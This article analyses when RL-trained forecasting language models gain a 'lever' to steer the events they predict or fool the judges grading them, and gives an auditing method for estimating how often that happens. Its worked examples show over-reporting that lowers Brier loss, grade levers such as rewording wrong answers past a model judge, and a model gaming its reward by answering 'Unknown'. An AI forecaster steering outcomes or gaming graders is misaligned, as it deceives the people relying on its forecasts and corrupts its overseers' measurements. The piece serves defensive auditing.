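# How often training gives a forecasting AI a lever on the outcome it predicts, and how many successes it takes to learn to use it

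## How forecasting models are scored, and when a forecast can change the event

A forecasting model is a language model that developers train to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a candidate will win a runoff, whether inflation will pass 4%, or whether two governments will sign a treaty. The developers compare each stated probability with what later happened, turn the difference into a score, and adjust the model to make the kinds of output that scored well more common. Because the score is based on the actual outcome, nobody has to grade the answers by hand.

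A forecaster can do well on such a score by reading the evidence better or by making the event match its forecast. Someone predicting tomorrow's rainfall can only do the first. A widely trusted system that puts the probability of a bank run at 90% can also do the second, because depositors who read the forecast may withdraw their money. Whether a model in training learns to influence events depends on how often it gets the chance and how many successful attempts it takes to learn the behaviour.

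### One training episode

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) prints the full input for one of its questions, whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. The prediction date is December 3, 2025. The model receives the resolution criteria, under which an informal understanding does not count, and summaries of ten news articles from the preceding two weeks. In one, a Ukrainian official says that negotiators have reached "core terms"; in another, the Kremlin rules out major concessions. The model reasons in text and ends with a number between 0 and 1.

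A separate system, the resolver, then checks news from after the prediction date and records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The resolver has no access to the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the recorded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, but training maximises reward, so the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

The model answers each question eight times, and each sampled attempt is called a rollout. Suppose four rollouts end in a forecast of 0.1 and four in 0.3, and the two sides sign nothing. The Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05. The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, called the group baseline, from each rollout's reward, which leaves the first four with +0.04 and the other four with −0.04. It then makes the text of the first four more likely and that of the others less likely.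 One episode consists of the question, the forecasts, and the score that updates the model.

If the two sides had signed, the scores would have been 0.81 for the rollouts at 0.1 and 0.49 for the rollouts at 0.3, and the rollouts at 0.3 would have come out ahead by a larger margin, with +0.16 against −0.16. The two forecasts do equally well on average when the true chance of a signature is 20%, halfway between them. The rollouts at 0.1 do better on average if the chance is lower than that, and the rollouts at 0.3 do better if it is higher. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 0.1 was a good forecast, but over thousands of questions the updates push the model's probabilities towards the true chances.

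### Why honesty pays, and on what condition

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, who train a forecasting agent on the negative Brier score, give the strict version: whatever the true distribution of outcomes, reporting that distribution earns the best expected score, and every other report earns less. For the Brier score the reason is visible in one line of algebra. If the event has true chance q and the forecaster reports p, then

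expected Brier loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecaster's inaccuracy. The second measures the event's unpredictability, which is 0.25 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. A forecaster who cannot influence q can reduce only the first term, which is zero only when p = q.

This reasoning depends on the condition "cannot touch q". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on scoring rules takes this condition for granted. It traces an explicit statement of it to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Current training methods still rely on this assumption. Ye and colleagues' proof that subtracting the group baseline preserves the scoring rule's incentive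 assumes that the model's reports are drawn "independently of the common outcome". That is reasonable for many questions, but whether it holds depends on the question and not on the choice of scoring rule.

### When the forecast moves the event

If the forecast can change the event, the fixed chance q becomes a function f(p), the true chance of the event once the forecaster has reported p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use this influence function in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* to study what a score-maximising forecaster would report. The expected loss is now (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). The forecast p appears in both terms, so the forecaster can lower its loss by being accurate or by making the event more predictable.

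Suppose all the potential backers of a crowdfunding campaign see the same public forecast, p, of the probability that it will reach its target. The campaign's actual chance of success is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. This is 30% if the forecast is 0 and rises to 80% if the forecast is 1, because more people join in.

| Report p | True chance f(p) | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
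| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast is 0.6, because if the model forecasts 0.6, the chance of the event is 0.6. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, meaning that it is accurate once its own effect on the event is counted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor, the corresponding idea for whole models, as one that cannot be refuted by the data it brings about.

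However, reports above 0.6 get a better expected score. A report of 0.8 raises the chance to 0.7, and the loss falls from 0.24 to 0.22 even though the forecast is now ten percentage points too high. A report of 1 is twenty points too high, but the loss falls to 0.20. This is the performative optimum, the forecast with the best expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. In this example the loss simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so it falls by 0.01 for every ten points added to the forecast, all the way up to 1. Output that moves the outcome in a direction that improves the forecaster's score is steering, whether or not the model intends it.

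On a question like the crowdfunding one, steering the outcome would improve the Brier score by 0.04, almost twice the average improvement from the whole training run in the experiment with the ceasefire question. In that experiment, the best of the five scoring rules that Turtel and colleagues tried reduced the average loss on unseen questions from 0.186 to 0.165.

That comparison overstates the typical gain from steering, because a slope of 0.5 is a large influence. The example is one case of what Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls drift, in which the true chance moves some fraction α of the way from its original value q towards the forecast. Here q is 0.6 and α is 0.5. Chan also derives the best report under the Brier score for weaker influence. When α is below 0.5 and there is no penalty for misreporting, the best report is q + α(2q − 1)/(2 − 4α),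 cut off at 0 and 1. For q = 0.6 and α = 0.1, this is 0.6125. The forecaster moves its report by about one percentage point, and its expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.239875. For weak influence, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of α. A forecast can therefore have a real effect on an event and still give training almost nothing to reinforce, so it is important to set a minimum effect before counting such cases.

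The direction of the distortion also varies. Under drift, the optimal forecast is too high for events that are likelier than not and too low for unlikely ones, because both shifts make the outcome more certain. In Chan's second model, the distortion goes the other way. A confident prediction that a candidate will win keeps that candidate's voters at home and makes the race closer, so the optimal forecast is nearer to 50% than the true probability. In some situations, no honest forecast exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose distancing, which prevents the cases, while a forecast of few cases leaves the virus to spread.

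Other proper scoring rules have the same problem as the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule there are influence functions with a single fixed point that is not the best report, and that under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies, the best report is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, they can construct rules that keep the forecaster's report close to the truth, but only by making the stakes vary exponentially across the probability scale. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the inaccuracy column of the table, which would favour 0.6. But this requires estimating the event's true chance under the forecast, and their estimator needs at least two outcomes from the same conditions, while a ceasefire question resolves only once.

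### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

The example shows that the incentive exists, since a forecaster who knows f and maximises expected score will over-report. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f. A language model starts training without that knowledge and can learn the effect of its forecasts from rollouts and rewards only where the rewards reflect that effect to some degree. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the same work, point out that historical training data contain no case in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, so it is unclear how a model trained on such data will behave when its prediction does affect the outcome.

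The forecast a model settles on depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Performative Prediction* that, in machine learning generally, the stable model and the optimal one can differ. Oesterheld and colleagues find that procedures tend, under suitable conditions, to settle at fixed points if they repeatedly improve the forecast while holding the outcome distribution constant, then let the world respond. In the crowdfunding case, such a procedure would end at 0.6. With the same scoring rule, a procedure that compares the scores of different forecasts, including each forecast's effect on the event, would end at 1.

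Three training regimes differ in how much room they leave for a forecast to change the event. In the first, the model trains on questions that have already resolved, using only evidence available up to a past date. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. It describes the outcomes as "independent of the model" and notes that it did not evaluate feedback loops from deployment.

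In the second, the model forecasts events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent search the web each evening and forecast events due the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The system stores the forecast, looks up the outcome a day later, calculates the reward and updates the model.

In the third regime, which begins after release, people read the model's forecasts and act on them, and the developers train on the outcomes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that selecting models or outputs by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer the world, and they forbid such selection in their own design.

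A policy-gradient learner samples outputs and makes each one more or less likely in proportion to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. It cannot directly reinforce an output that it never samples. The learner in the ceasefire episode is of this kind and uses a variant of the GRPO algorithm.

A value-based learner instead keeps an estimate of the expected reward for each possible output. It usually picks the output with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. It comes to prefer steering when its estimate for a steering output exceeds its estimate for the honest one.

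Whether the incentive turns into behaviour depends on two quantities. The first is the lever rate, λ, which is the share of rewarded episodes that contain a lever above the stated minimum effect. A lever is a causal path by which the forecast, its wording or the model's use of tools can change the event before it resolves. The second is the number of rewarded steering samples a learner needs before it learns to steer. A rewarded steering sample is a rollout that steered in an episode with a lever and whose higher score entered an update. The lever rate limits how many of these samples a run can produce. If a run has 50,000 rollouts, one episode in a thousand has a lever, and the model steers in one in ten of the rollouts where it can, the expected number of samples is five.

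The rest of the run can counteract those five. On a question with the same 60% chance but no lever, reporting 1 has an expected loss of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for an honest report. A model that could not tell the two kinds of question apart would gain from always reporting 1 only if more than four-fifths of such questions had the crowdfunding lever. At any realistic λ, the model needs enough samples to learn when to steer as well as how.

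## How to test an episode for a lever and estimate the lever rate

To estimate the lever rate, an auditor draws a random sample of training episodes, decides whether each one contains a lever, and extrapolates from the count to the rest of the run. The second step is the hard one, because a question can concern something that people fully control and still give the forecaster no way to influence it.

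### Four questions for each episode

The auditor needs the whole record of the episode: the model's output, its tool calls, the times at which anything left the system, the outcome and the score. The questions, in order, are:

1. Did any person or system receive the output before the event resolved?
2. Could a recipient affect the event?
3. Would a different output have changed what that recipient did?
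4. Did the resulting score reach an update of the model?

If any answer is "no", the episode contains no lever, because a lever needs an unbroken causal path from the output to the event and back to the model. Research on agents' incentives uses a similar criterion. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) represents a decision as a diagram of causal arrows, in which an agent has an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states formally that a decision does not influence an outcome if no path leads from the decision to the outcome. A path only makes influence possible, and the effect may be large or too small to matter.

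Checking access first saves work, because access records show whether a forecast left storage, whereas finding out what somebody would have done with a different forecast takes an experiment or a judgement. Economists have long distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can change events. In their survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this distinction to a 1954 paper by Grunberg and Modigliani. If a training system keeps every forecast private until the event resolves, the auditor can check the storage once instead of judging thousands of forecasts separately.

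A forecast gives the AI a lever only if it affects what the recipient does. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) says that a prediction affects the outcome through the reaction to it. If a hospital phones every discharged patient regardless of risk score, the score has no effect on the calls, even if staff read it first.

The check on updates can remove a large share of episodes. Over five days, the live training system that Han and colleagues built discarded an average of 35.65% of questions because it could not retrieve their outcomes at the scheduled time. A forecast on one of those questions might still have affected events, but the model could not have learned from it.

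### Five questions sorted

Suppose a developer publishes a model's forecasts some hours before each event resolves and later trains the model on the scores. The answers to the first and last test questions are then "yes" for every forecast, so whether an episode counts as having a lever depends on the recipients.

| Question | Who could affect the event? | Would a different forecast change what they do? | Event lever? |
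|---|---|---|---|
| Will the high in Dallas be 84–85°F? | Nobody | Does not arise | No |
| Who will win a football match? | Players and coaches | Hardly ever | No, as a rule |
| Will a share close above a set price? | Traders with enough money | Only if they trade on the forecast | Sometimes |
| Which words will Google say on its earnings call? | The speakers | Only if they read it and care | Sometimes |
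| Will this patient return to hospital within 30 days? | The clinician who sees the score | Yes, if the score decides the care | Yes |

The temperature question shows that a forecast can be important without affecting the outcome. Airlines, food processors and electric utilities all plan around tomorrow's high, according to Crosier (2026) in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, and one extra degree on a hot day can add hundreds of megawatts to a city's demand for power. But none of these organizations can change the temperature. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) make the same point in *When Predictions Shape Reality* about a hurricane forecast, which may save many lives but does not move the storm.

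The football match between Shimizu S-Pulse and V-Varen Nagasaki comes from a benchmark that Han and colleagues publish alongside their training system. The players can affect the result, but they try to win whether the forecast puts their chance at 40% or 60%. An auditor would have to reassess the episode if a coach used the forecast to decide whether to rest the best players.

For the share price, much depends on how the question settles. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a contract on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The contract paid $1 if Bitcoin ended a five-minute window higher than it began. After it launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was 3.9 times as large in windows where the odds were near even,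 and prices partly reversed within seconds, which suggests that traders were pushing the price rather than reacting to news. In windows with the largest late pushes, when the push went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

In August Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and soon it was averaging over the last 60 seconds. The pattern largely disappeared. Two questions about the same asset can therefore differ in whether anyone can move the answer. But these traders were responding to their own bets, so the auditor of a forecasting model still has to find out whether anyone with enough money to move the price trades on the model's forecasts.

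The earnings-call question, also from the benchmark, offers 22 options, including "Banana" and "CAPTCHA". The speakers fully control the answer. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) gives $84,000 as the total bet on the words of that call. DL News reported that Armstrong told listeners he had been "tracking the prediction market".

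So a recipient saw the forecasts and settled the event in seconds, but it is less clear that the odds mattered. Armstrong might have read the same list if the market had put each word at 20% instead of 80%. In that case, the existence of the market changed the event, rather than the forecast. A model would have a stronger lever if its forecast gave the speaker the idea of saying a word than if it attached a number to a word already on the list.

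The readmission question has the clearest path from forecast to outcome. *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an app at Houston Methodist's hospitals that scored patients with chronic lung disease on their first day. High scores led to specialist consultations, medication reviews and early follow-up appointments. Readmissions fell from 15.2% to 7.9% in the high-risk group and from 3.9% to 3.6% in the low-risk group. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals may account for part of the fall. The score and the care plan were also introduced together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* lists a 2020 study that compared another hospital, which had adopted an AI readmission tool, with similar hospitals that had not. Readmissions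 also fell at the hospital with the tool, especially among high-risk patients.

The last of the four questions matters even in Houston. Wang and colleagues trained their network on patient visits from 2013 and 2014, before the app existed. The app's later effect on patients becomes a lever only if someone retrains the network on those patients' outcomes.

### Levers on the event and levers on the grade

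On April 15, 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a sudden rise in temperature, and a Polymarket user who had bet $119 on a warm day made $21,398. No other station nearby recorded the rise. French police were investigating possible tampering, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Weather enthusiasts suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a hairdryer or a lighter, which would have raised the recorded temperature without changing the air temperature in Paris.

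A path of this kind is a grade lever, meaning that the output changes the recorded result or the mark without changing the event. A forecasting model is more likely to be able to influence a judge than a thermometer reading. If a language model reads the forecaster's full answer and decides whether it was correct, a confident explanation or an answer that fits several outcomes may lead to the wrong mark. Developers can prevent this by keeping the answer from whoever establishes the outcome, as in the ceasefire example. Han and colleagues use separate programs to fetch results from each source, then calculate the reward by arithmetic.

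An auditor can find grade levers by asking the same four questions with "the recorded result" in place of "the event", but should count them separately from levers on the event. Even the Dallas question can have a grade lever, so a combined total could come entirely from a gullible judge, with no forecast able to influence the world. The remedies also differ, since hiding a forecast from the public does not remove a grade lever if the judge still reads the forecast.

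Some cases are hard to classify as acting on the event or on the grade. If a question asks for the reading at a named sensor, heating the sensor makes "yes" the correct answer. A workable convention is to treat the air temperature as the event and everything between it and the recorded answer as the grade, so heating the sensor acts on the grade. Under this convention, a late burst of trading that moves a share price is an event lever, because the question is about the price.

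### Fixing the minimum effect before counting

Almost any public forecast might influence somebody slightly, so counting levers requires a numerical minimum for influence. Without that minimum, an imaginative auditor could find a lever in most public episodes and a sceptical one in none, and either could adjust the standard after seeing the results. Fybish and Susnjak sort influence into low, medium and high, but they acknowledge that assigning a case to a level is subjective.

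The number should refer to outputs the model might produce. Suppose the auditor counts a lever only if switching between two such outputs would change the event's probability by at least five percentage points. The Houston figures, taken at face value, show a difference of 7.3 points for high-risk patients, which meets the threshold. A low-risk patient started with only a 3.9% chance of readmission, so even a mistaken high score that triggered the full care plan could not have lowered that chance by five points.

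Very small effects are also nearly impossible to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for whether predictions change outcomes. Comparing what happened after high and low forecasts is not enough, because a good forecaster gives high probabilities to events that were likely anyway. Their test assigns a prediction of 0 or 1 to each case at random and compares the outcomes. If the event has probability a after one prediction and b after the other, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

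N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

N is about 190 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, about 770 for 50% and 55%, and about 19,200 for 50% and 51%. These are minimums, because with samples this small a real effect of the given size reaches statistical significance only about half the time. A finding of "no lever" can therefore only mean "no lever above the stated minimum".

Auditors have to run this test on a type of question rather than a single episode, because they can't observe when the same patient goes home both with and without the score. They can, for example, randomly withhold some scores from clinicians and apply the result to similar episodes.

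### From a sample to a rate

If an auditor finds a lever in k of n rewarded episodes chosen by simple random sampling, the estimate of the lever rate λ is k/n. If the auditor finds none, λ may still be above zero, and its 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n. This bound is the value of λ at which the chance that n independent episodes all lack a lever, (1 − λ)ⁿ, equals 5%.

Finding no levers in 3,000 episodes only bounds λ below 0.1%. A run of 50,000 episodes could still contain 50 levers, and with eight rollouts per question the model would have 400 chances to use them. Bounding λ below 0.01% takes 30,000 episodes with no levers. If the auditor finds one lever in n episodes, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

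These bounds assume that auditors recognise every lever. If they catch only 60%, the bound for a sample in which they find none rises to 5/n. Mixing some episodes with known levers into the sample shows how many the auditors miss.

Levers are likely to cluster in a few types of question, and a simple random sample may hardly touch those types. Suppose that 1% of episodes concern statements by people who might read the forecast, that one in ten of these has a lever, and that no other episode does. The true λ is 0.1%. A sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of these episodes and three levers, and one time in twenty it would include no levers at all. If the auditor instead draws 300 of the 3,000 episodes from this type, the expected number of levers is 30. The auditor then weights each type's rate by its share of the run:

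λ = Σ (share of the run) × (levers found / episodes audited).

The estimate here is 0.01 × 30/300, again 0.1%, but the standard error falls from about 0.06 percentage points to 0.02. The shares must be calculated from the episodes that were used in a training update. Han and colleagues start with about 2,047 candidate questions a day and keep 500, chosen to balance subjects, so the mix of candidates differs from the mix in training.

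Stratifying does little to rule out levers in the remaining 99% of the run, where finding no levers in 2,700 episodes is still consistent with a lever rate of about 0.11%. For those types of episode, an argument that covers every case, such as that nobody can change tomorrow's temperature, is more useful than a larger sample.

### Common errors

Whether an episode has a lever depends on its information paths, not its topic. The type of question only helps an auditor decide where to look. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, studied the same kind of question as Wang and colleagues, using 41,935 past discharges. Their model did not trigger any of the nursing care they describe, so its scores could not have changed who was readmitted. An auditor who marked every readmission question as having a lever would be wrong about all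 of these cases.

Auditors also go wrong by treating copies of one question as independent. Kalshi, another prediction market, splits a single day's high temperature into several yes-or-no bets, so a training set built from them can contain many questions about one event. Sampling multiple rollouts per question inflates the count further. Han and colleagues sample four, which makes 2,000 rollouts a day but at most 500 outcomes. If 3,000 audited items come from only 300 separate events, the upper bound is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. Han and colleagues' system groups similar questions and keeps one from each group, which reduces the problem within a day. The problem can still recur across days if the same source supplies the same kind of question each evening.

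Tool calls and logs are the easiest paths to overlook. The system that Han and colleagues built holds back the forecast, but the agent's search queries go to an outside company immediately. A search query is unlikely to change an event, but an agent with tools for posting messages, sending email or placing trades could change one even while its forecast is held back. The forecast can also leak through a log or dashboard that employees or other AI agents read before the event resolves.

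## Training on questions that have already resolved

If a developer trains a forecaster only on questions whose outcomes are already on record, the event lever rate is zero. A forecast written in 2026, for example, cannot change the result of a 2025 vote. The influence function f(p) is therefore constant for each question, equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. All rollouts on a question share the same outcome, so their rewards differ only because of the probabilities they report.

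If a question resolved before the model made its forecast, the forecast cannot have influenced the outcome. An auditor can establish this from the order of events, without sampling any episodes. It holds even for earnings calls and hospital readmissions, where a forecast published beforehand might have strongly affected the outcome. It also holds when the model has tools that act on the world, since an agent that emailed the speaker would be writing to someone who had already given the speech. In other settings, the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event usually needs defending case by case. Ye and colleagues state this assumption in the proof behind AlphaBet, writing that the distribution of outcomes "does not depend on the forecasting policy", where the policy is the model's way of choosing its outputs.

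Training on resolved questions prevents a forecast from influencing its outcome only if the outcome came before the model made the forecast. Suppose a company publishes forecasts in March, waits for the events to resolve in June, and trains on the saved forecasts in July. Every question has resolved by the time training starts, but readers had three months to act on the forecasts. An auditor should therefore compare the time each event resolved with the time the model produced the forecast, rather than with the date of the training run.

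### Five current set-ups

*Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, has the simplest arrangement. Its 5,120 training questions carry prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025. A separate language model with frozen weights judged every outcome before training began, without seeing any forecasts. The reward is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.9 earns −0.11 if the event happened and −2.30 if it did not. With four rollouts per question, one pass through the data produces 20,480 forecasts, none of which could have affected an event. Any mistakes by the frozen model add noise to the rewards, but the forecaster cannot cause them.

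Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained a model called OpenForecaster on about 52,000 short-answer questions, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. Other language models wrote the short-answer questions from news articles and took the answers from the same articles. With eight rollouts per question in each of five passes, the model made more than two million forecasts.

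The other three set-ups use events from Polymarket and train agents that look for their own evidence. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built an environment with 1,338 training events, in which an agent returns to the same event at several past dates and can search only the news published by then. They fine-tuned a small model on 1,028 of these events to imitate the research and forecasts of a larger one. AlphaBet applies reinforcement learning to 1,028 events from the same collection. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used 2,113 questions to train an agent that searches the live web.

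| System | Training questions | Rollouts per question | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-as-Label | 5,120 | 4 | Log score |
| OpenForecaster | about 54,000 | 8 | Accuracy plus Brier for free text, Brier for yes-or-no |
| AlphaBet | 1,028 events, 3,965 event-date pairs | 16 per pair | Negative Brier, with penalties for bad formatting |
| Forecast-Dojo (own study) | 1,028 events, 3,965 event-date pairs | Does not apply | None; imitation of a larger model |
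| Do Your Own Research | 2,113 | 8 | One minus Brier |

AlphaBet's agent reads stored copies of articles and runs code in a sandbox with no network connection, while the agent that Afifi and colleagues trained sends queries to an outside search service. In one recorded test, the second agent had to forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. It searched the web, tried to open two pages, and gave a probability of 20%. Its queries could not have affected the outcome because the question had already resolved to "no", but in live training, sending queries outside the system would be a reason to look more closely.

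### Judges, leaks and leaderboards

Several features of these systems let a model raise its score in ways other than forecasting well, and most of these features are unrelated to the event being predicted.

The forecaster's clearest lever on its grade is the judge that marks free-text answers. During OpenForecaster's training, a small language model decides whether each answer matches the reference answer. The event is over and the reference answer is fixed, but the mark still depends on how the forecaster words its reply.

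If the model gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence, the combined reward is −0.81 when the judge marks it wrong and 1.99 when the judge mistakenly marks it correct, a difference of 2.8. By comparison, steering the crowdfunding campaign improved the expected Brier score by 0.04. The free-text reward has a range three times as wide, but after adjusting for that, the gain from getting a wrong answer past the judge is still about 23 times as large.

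Chandak and colleagues used a different judge for testing because of this risk. The two judges agree on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them accurate at least 95% of the time. Those figures do not give the grade lever rate, because some errors, such as rejecting a correct nickname, cannot help a forecaster get a wrong answer accepted. To measure the rate, an auditor would take wrong answers, reword them without making them right, and count the questions on which some rewording passes. Even a low rate could matter. If it were one question in a thousand, the free-text data would contain about 52 such questions, and the model would have some 2,000 rollouts on them over five passes.

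The improvement under the second judge is good evidence that OpenForecaster's gains do not come mainly from exploiting the first judge's errors. It is weaker evidence that no exploitation happened, because both judges are language models and the same wording may cause errors in both.

A forecasting model gains a wider grade lever if the system that establishes the outcome reads the forecast first. This would happen if a developer gave a single model the question, the forecast and a search tool, and asked it for a score. Recording all outcomes before training prevents this, provided nobody updates the records later. Records do change. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) mention in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures.

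Leaked answers are a separate problem from levers of either kind. If a search tool returns an article from after the prediction date, the model can score well by reading the result, but doing so changes neither the event nor the record. Ye and colleagues' proof for AlphaBet assumes separately that the model cannot affect the outcome and that the evidence carries no information about the outcome beyond what the dated news contains. A run can badly violate the second assumption and still satisfy the first.

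Leaks are common, though. More than 40% of the questions selected by Chandak and colleagues' pipeline contained the answer word for word, and training without removing the leaks made the model a worse forecaster. Other answers can be deduced from the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and so nobody could have confirmed that answer yet. They found that the timing of the test gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and at least 10% in another. Such clues are a concern for steering because they could help a model tell resolved questions from live ones and behave differently on each.

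Choosing which checkpoint to release can reintroduce an event lever. Developers save many versions of a model during training and release the one that does best on some test. If that test is a public leaderboard of unresolved questions, and people read the forecasts before the questions resolve, a version that moves events toward its forecasts is more likely to be released. An auditor who looks only at training episodes would miss this effect, because leaderboard scores aren't used in gradient updates.

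This pressure is real but crude. Picking one of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information, which is enough to favour a version that already steers outcomes but hardly enough to create that behaviour from nothing. The pressure also does not arise in these systems as described, because Ye and colleagues chose AlphaBet's checkpoint using 80 resolved events, Chandak and colleagues used 207 resolved questions, and Turtel and colleagues did no checkpoint selection.

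Picking the top scorer can favor overconfident forecasters even when no forecast can affect the outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which many questions depend on who wins one evenly matched election. A forecaster that commits to one candidate has an even chance of scoring very well or very badly. Its average score is worse than an honest forecaster's, but it is much more likely to come first. An auditor who finds an overconfident model at the top of a leaderboard should consider this explanation before suspecting that the model influenced the outcomes.

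*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a borderline case. Levy trained small models on 512 Polymarket questions that had not resolved, using the current market price as the correct answer. The events were still open to influence, but their outcomes never entered the reward, so the models were in effect predicting the price. If the developer saves the prices before sampling any forecasts, the lever rate is zero, just as for resolved questions. If the developer publishes the forecasts and looks up the prices afterwards, traders who read the forecasts could move the prices towards them. An auditor should therefore check what quantity the reward compares with the forecast, and when that quantity was recorded.

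### Does a zero rate in training settle behaviour after release?

A model trained on resolved questions has never been rewarded for steering an outcome, but it might still steer outcomes once people read its forecasts.

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if no gradient runs through the effect of its predictions. The model might search over predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Selection other than gradient descent, such as competition between companies, might favour models that steer outcomes. A model trained entirely on historical data might carry its learned behaviour into a setting where it knows it can influence the outcome. Or developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

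Selection can favour forecasts that influence outcomes only if the data it uses includes outcomes the forecasts can affect. Resolved questions include none, and the leaderboard case covers the exception. Models built in a different way are outside the scope of these systems. The remaining routes are search and generalisation, which work together. The model learns in training to look for high-scoring outputs, and after release the highest-scoring output happens to be one that affects the event.

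Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers a model that learns from historical data to match its predictions to its beliefs. Such a model may never learn to optimise outcomes, because doing so "yields no advantage on the training data". The paper shows that if the model later makes predictions that influence outcomes, and models that influence correctly, it can settle only on fixed points. In the crowdfunding example, it would report 0.6 rather than 1. Some gradient updates ignore a forecast's influence even when it is real, but the argument about historical data does not depend on this, because forecasts cannot influence outcomes that have already happened.

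Treutlein and Hudson are right about the reward. What the reward cannot do is tell apart the models that the two sides have in mind. Suppose the crowdfunding campaign would succeed half the time if nobody published a forecast, and consider three things a model might have learned:

- to report the chance of the event as if its forecast had no effect. It reports 0.5, the true chance becomes 0.55, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25.
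- to report a probability that will be accurate once people have read it. It reports 0.6, and the loss is 0.24.
- to report whatever has the best expected score. It reports 1, and the loss is 0.20.

On a resolved question, all three give the same forecast, because a forecaster that can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting the chance of the event given the evidence. They earn identical rewards on every training question, so training on more of these questions will not favour one over another, and it neither rewards nor penalises steering.

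Training on resolved questions penalises a model that exaggerates all its forecasts, so steering could survive only if the model forecast honestly where it has no influence and distorted its forecasts where it does. To do that, a model must be able to predict roughly how its forecasts affect events, recognise when people will read them, and pursue a better score strongly enough to use both abilities.

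A model can easily learn that public forecasts move events without ever being rewarded for moving one. Language models' training text describes bank runs and bandwagon effects, and some resolved questions concern events that other people's forecasts may have changed, such as the Coinbase earnings call.

It is less clear whether training on resolved questions also makes a model pursue the score. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the Brier score alone, their model began to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its samples. It did so because guessing added little to its reward when it was unsure. Under their score, a best guess with a chance c of being right earns c² on average, so a 5% guess is worth 0.0025, while "Unknown" at zero confidence is worth 0. Once they added a reward for accuracy, the same guess was worth 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to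 about 4%. They also describe an example in which the model reasons about the Brier score itself.

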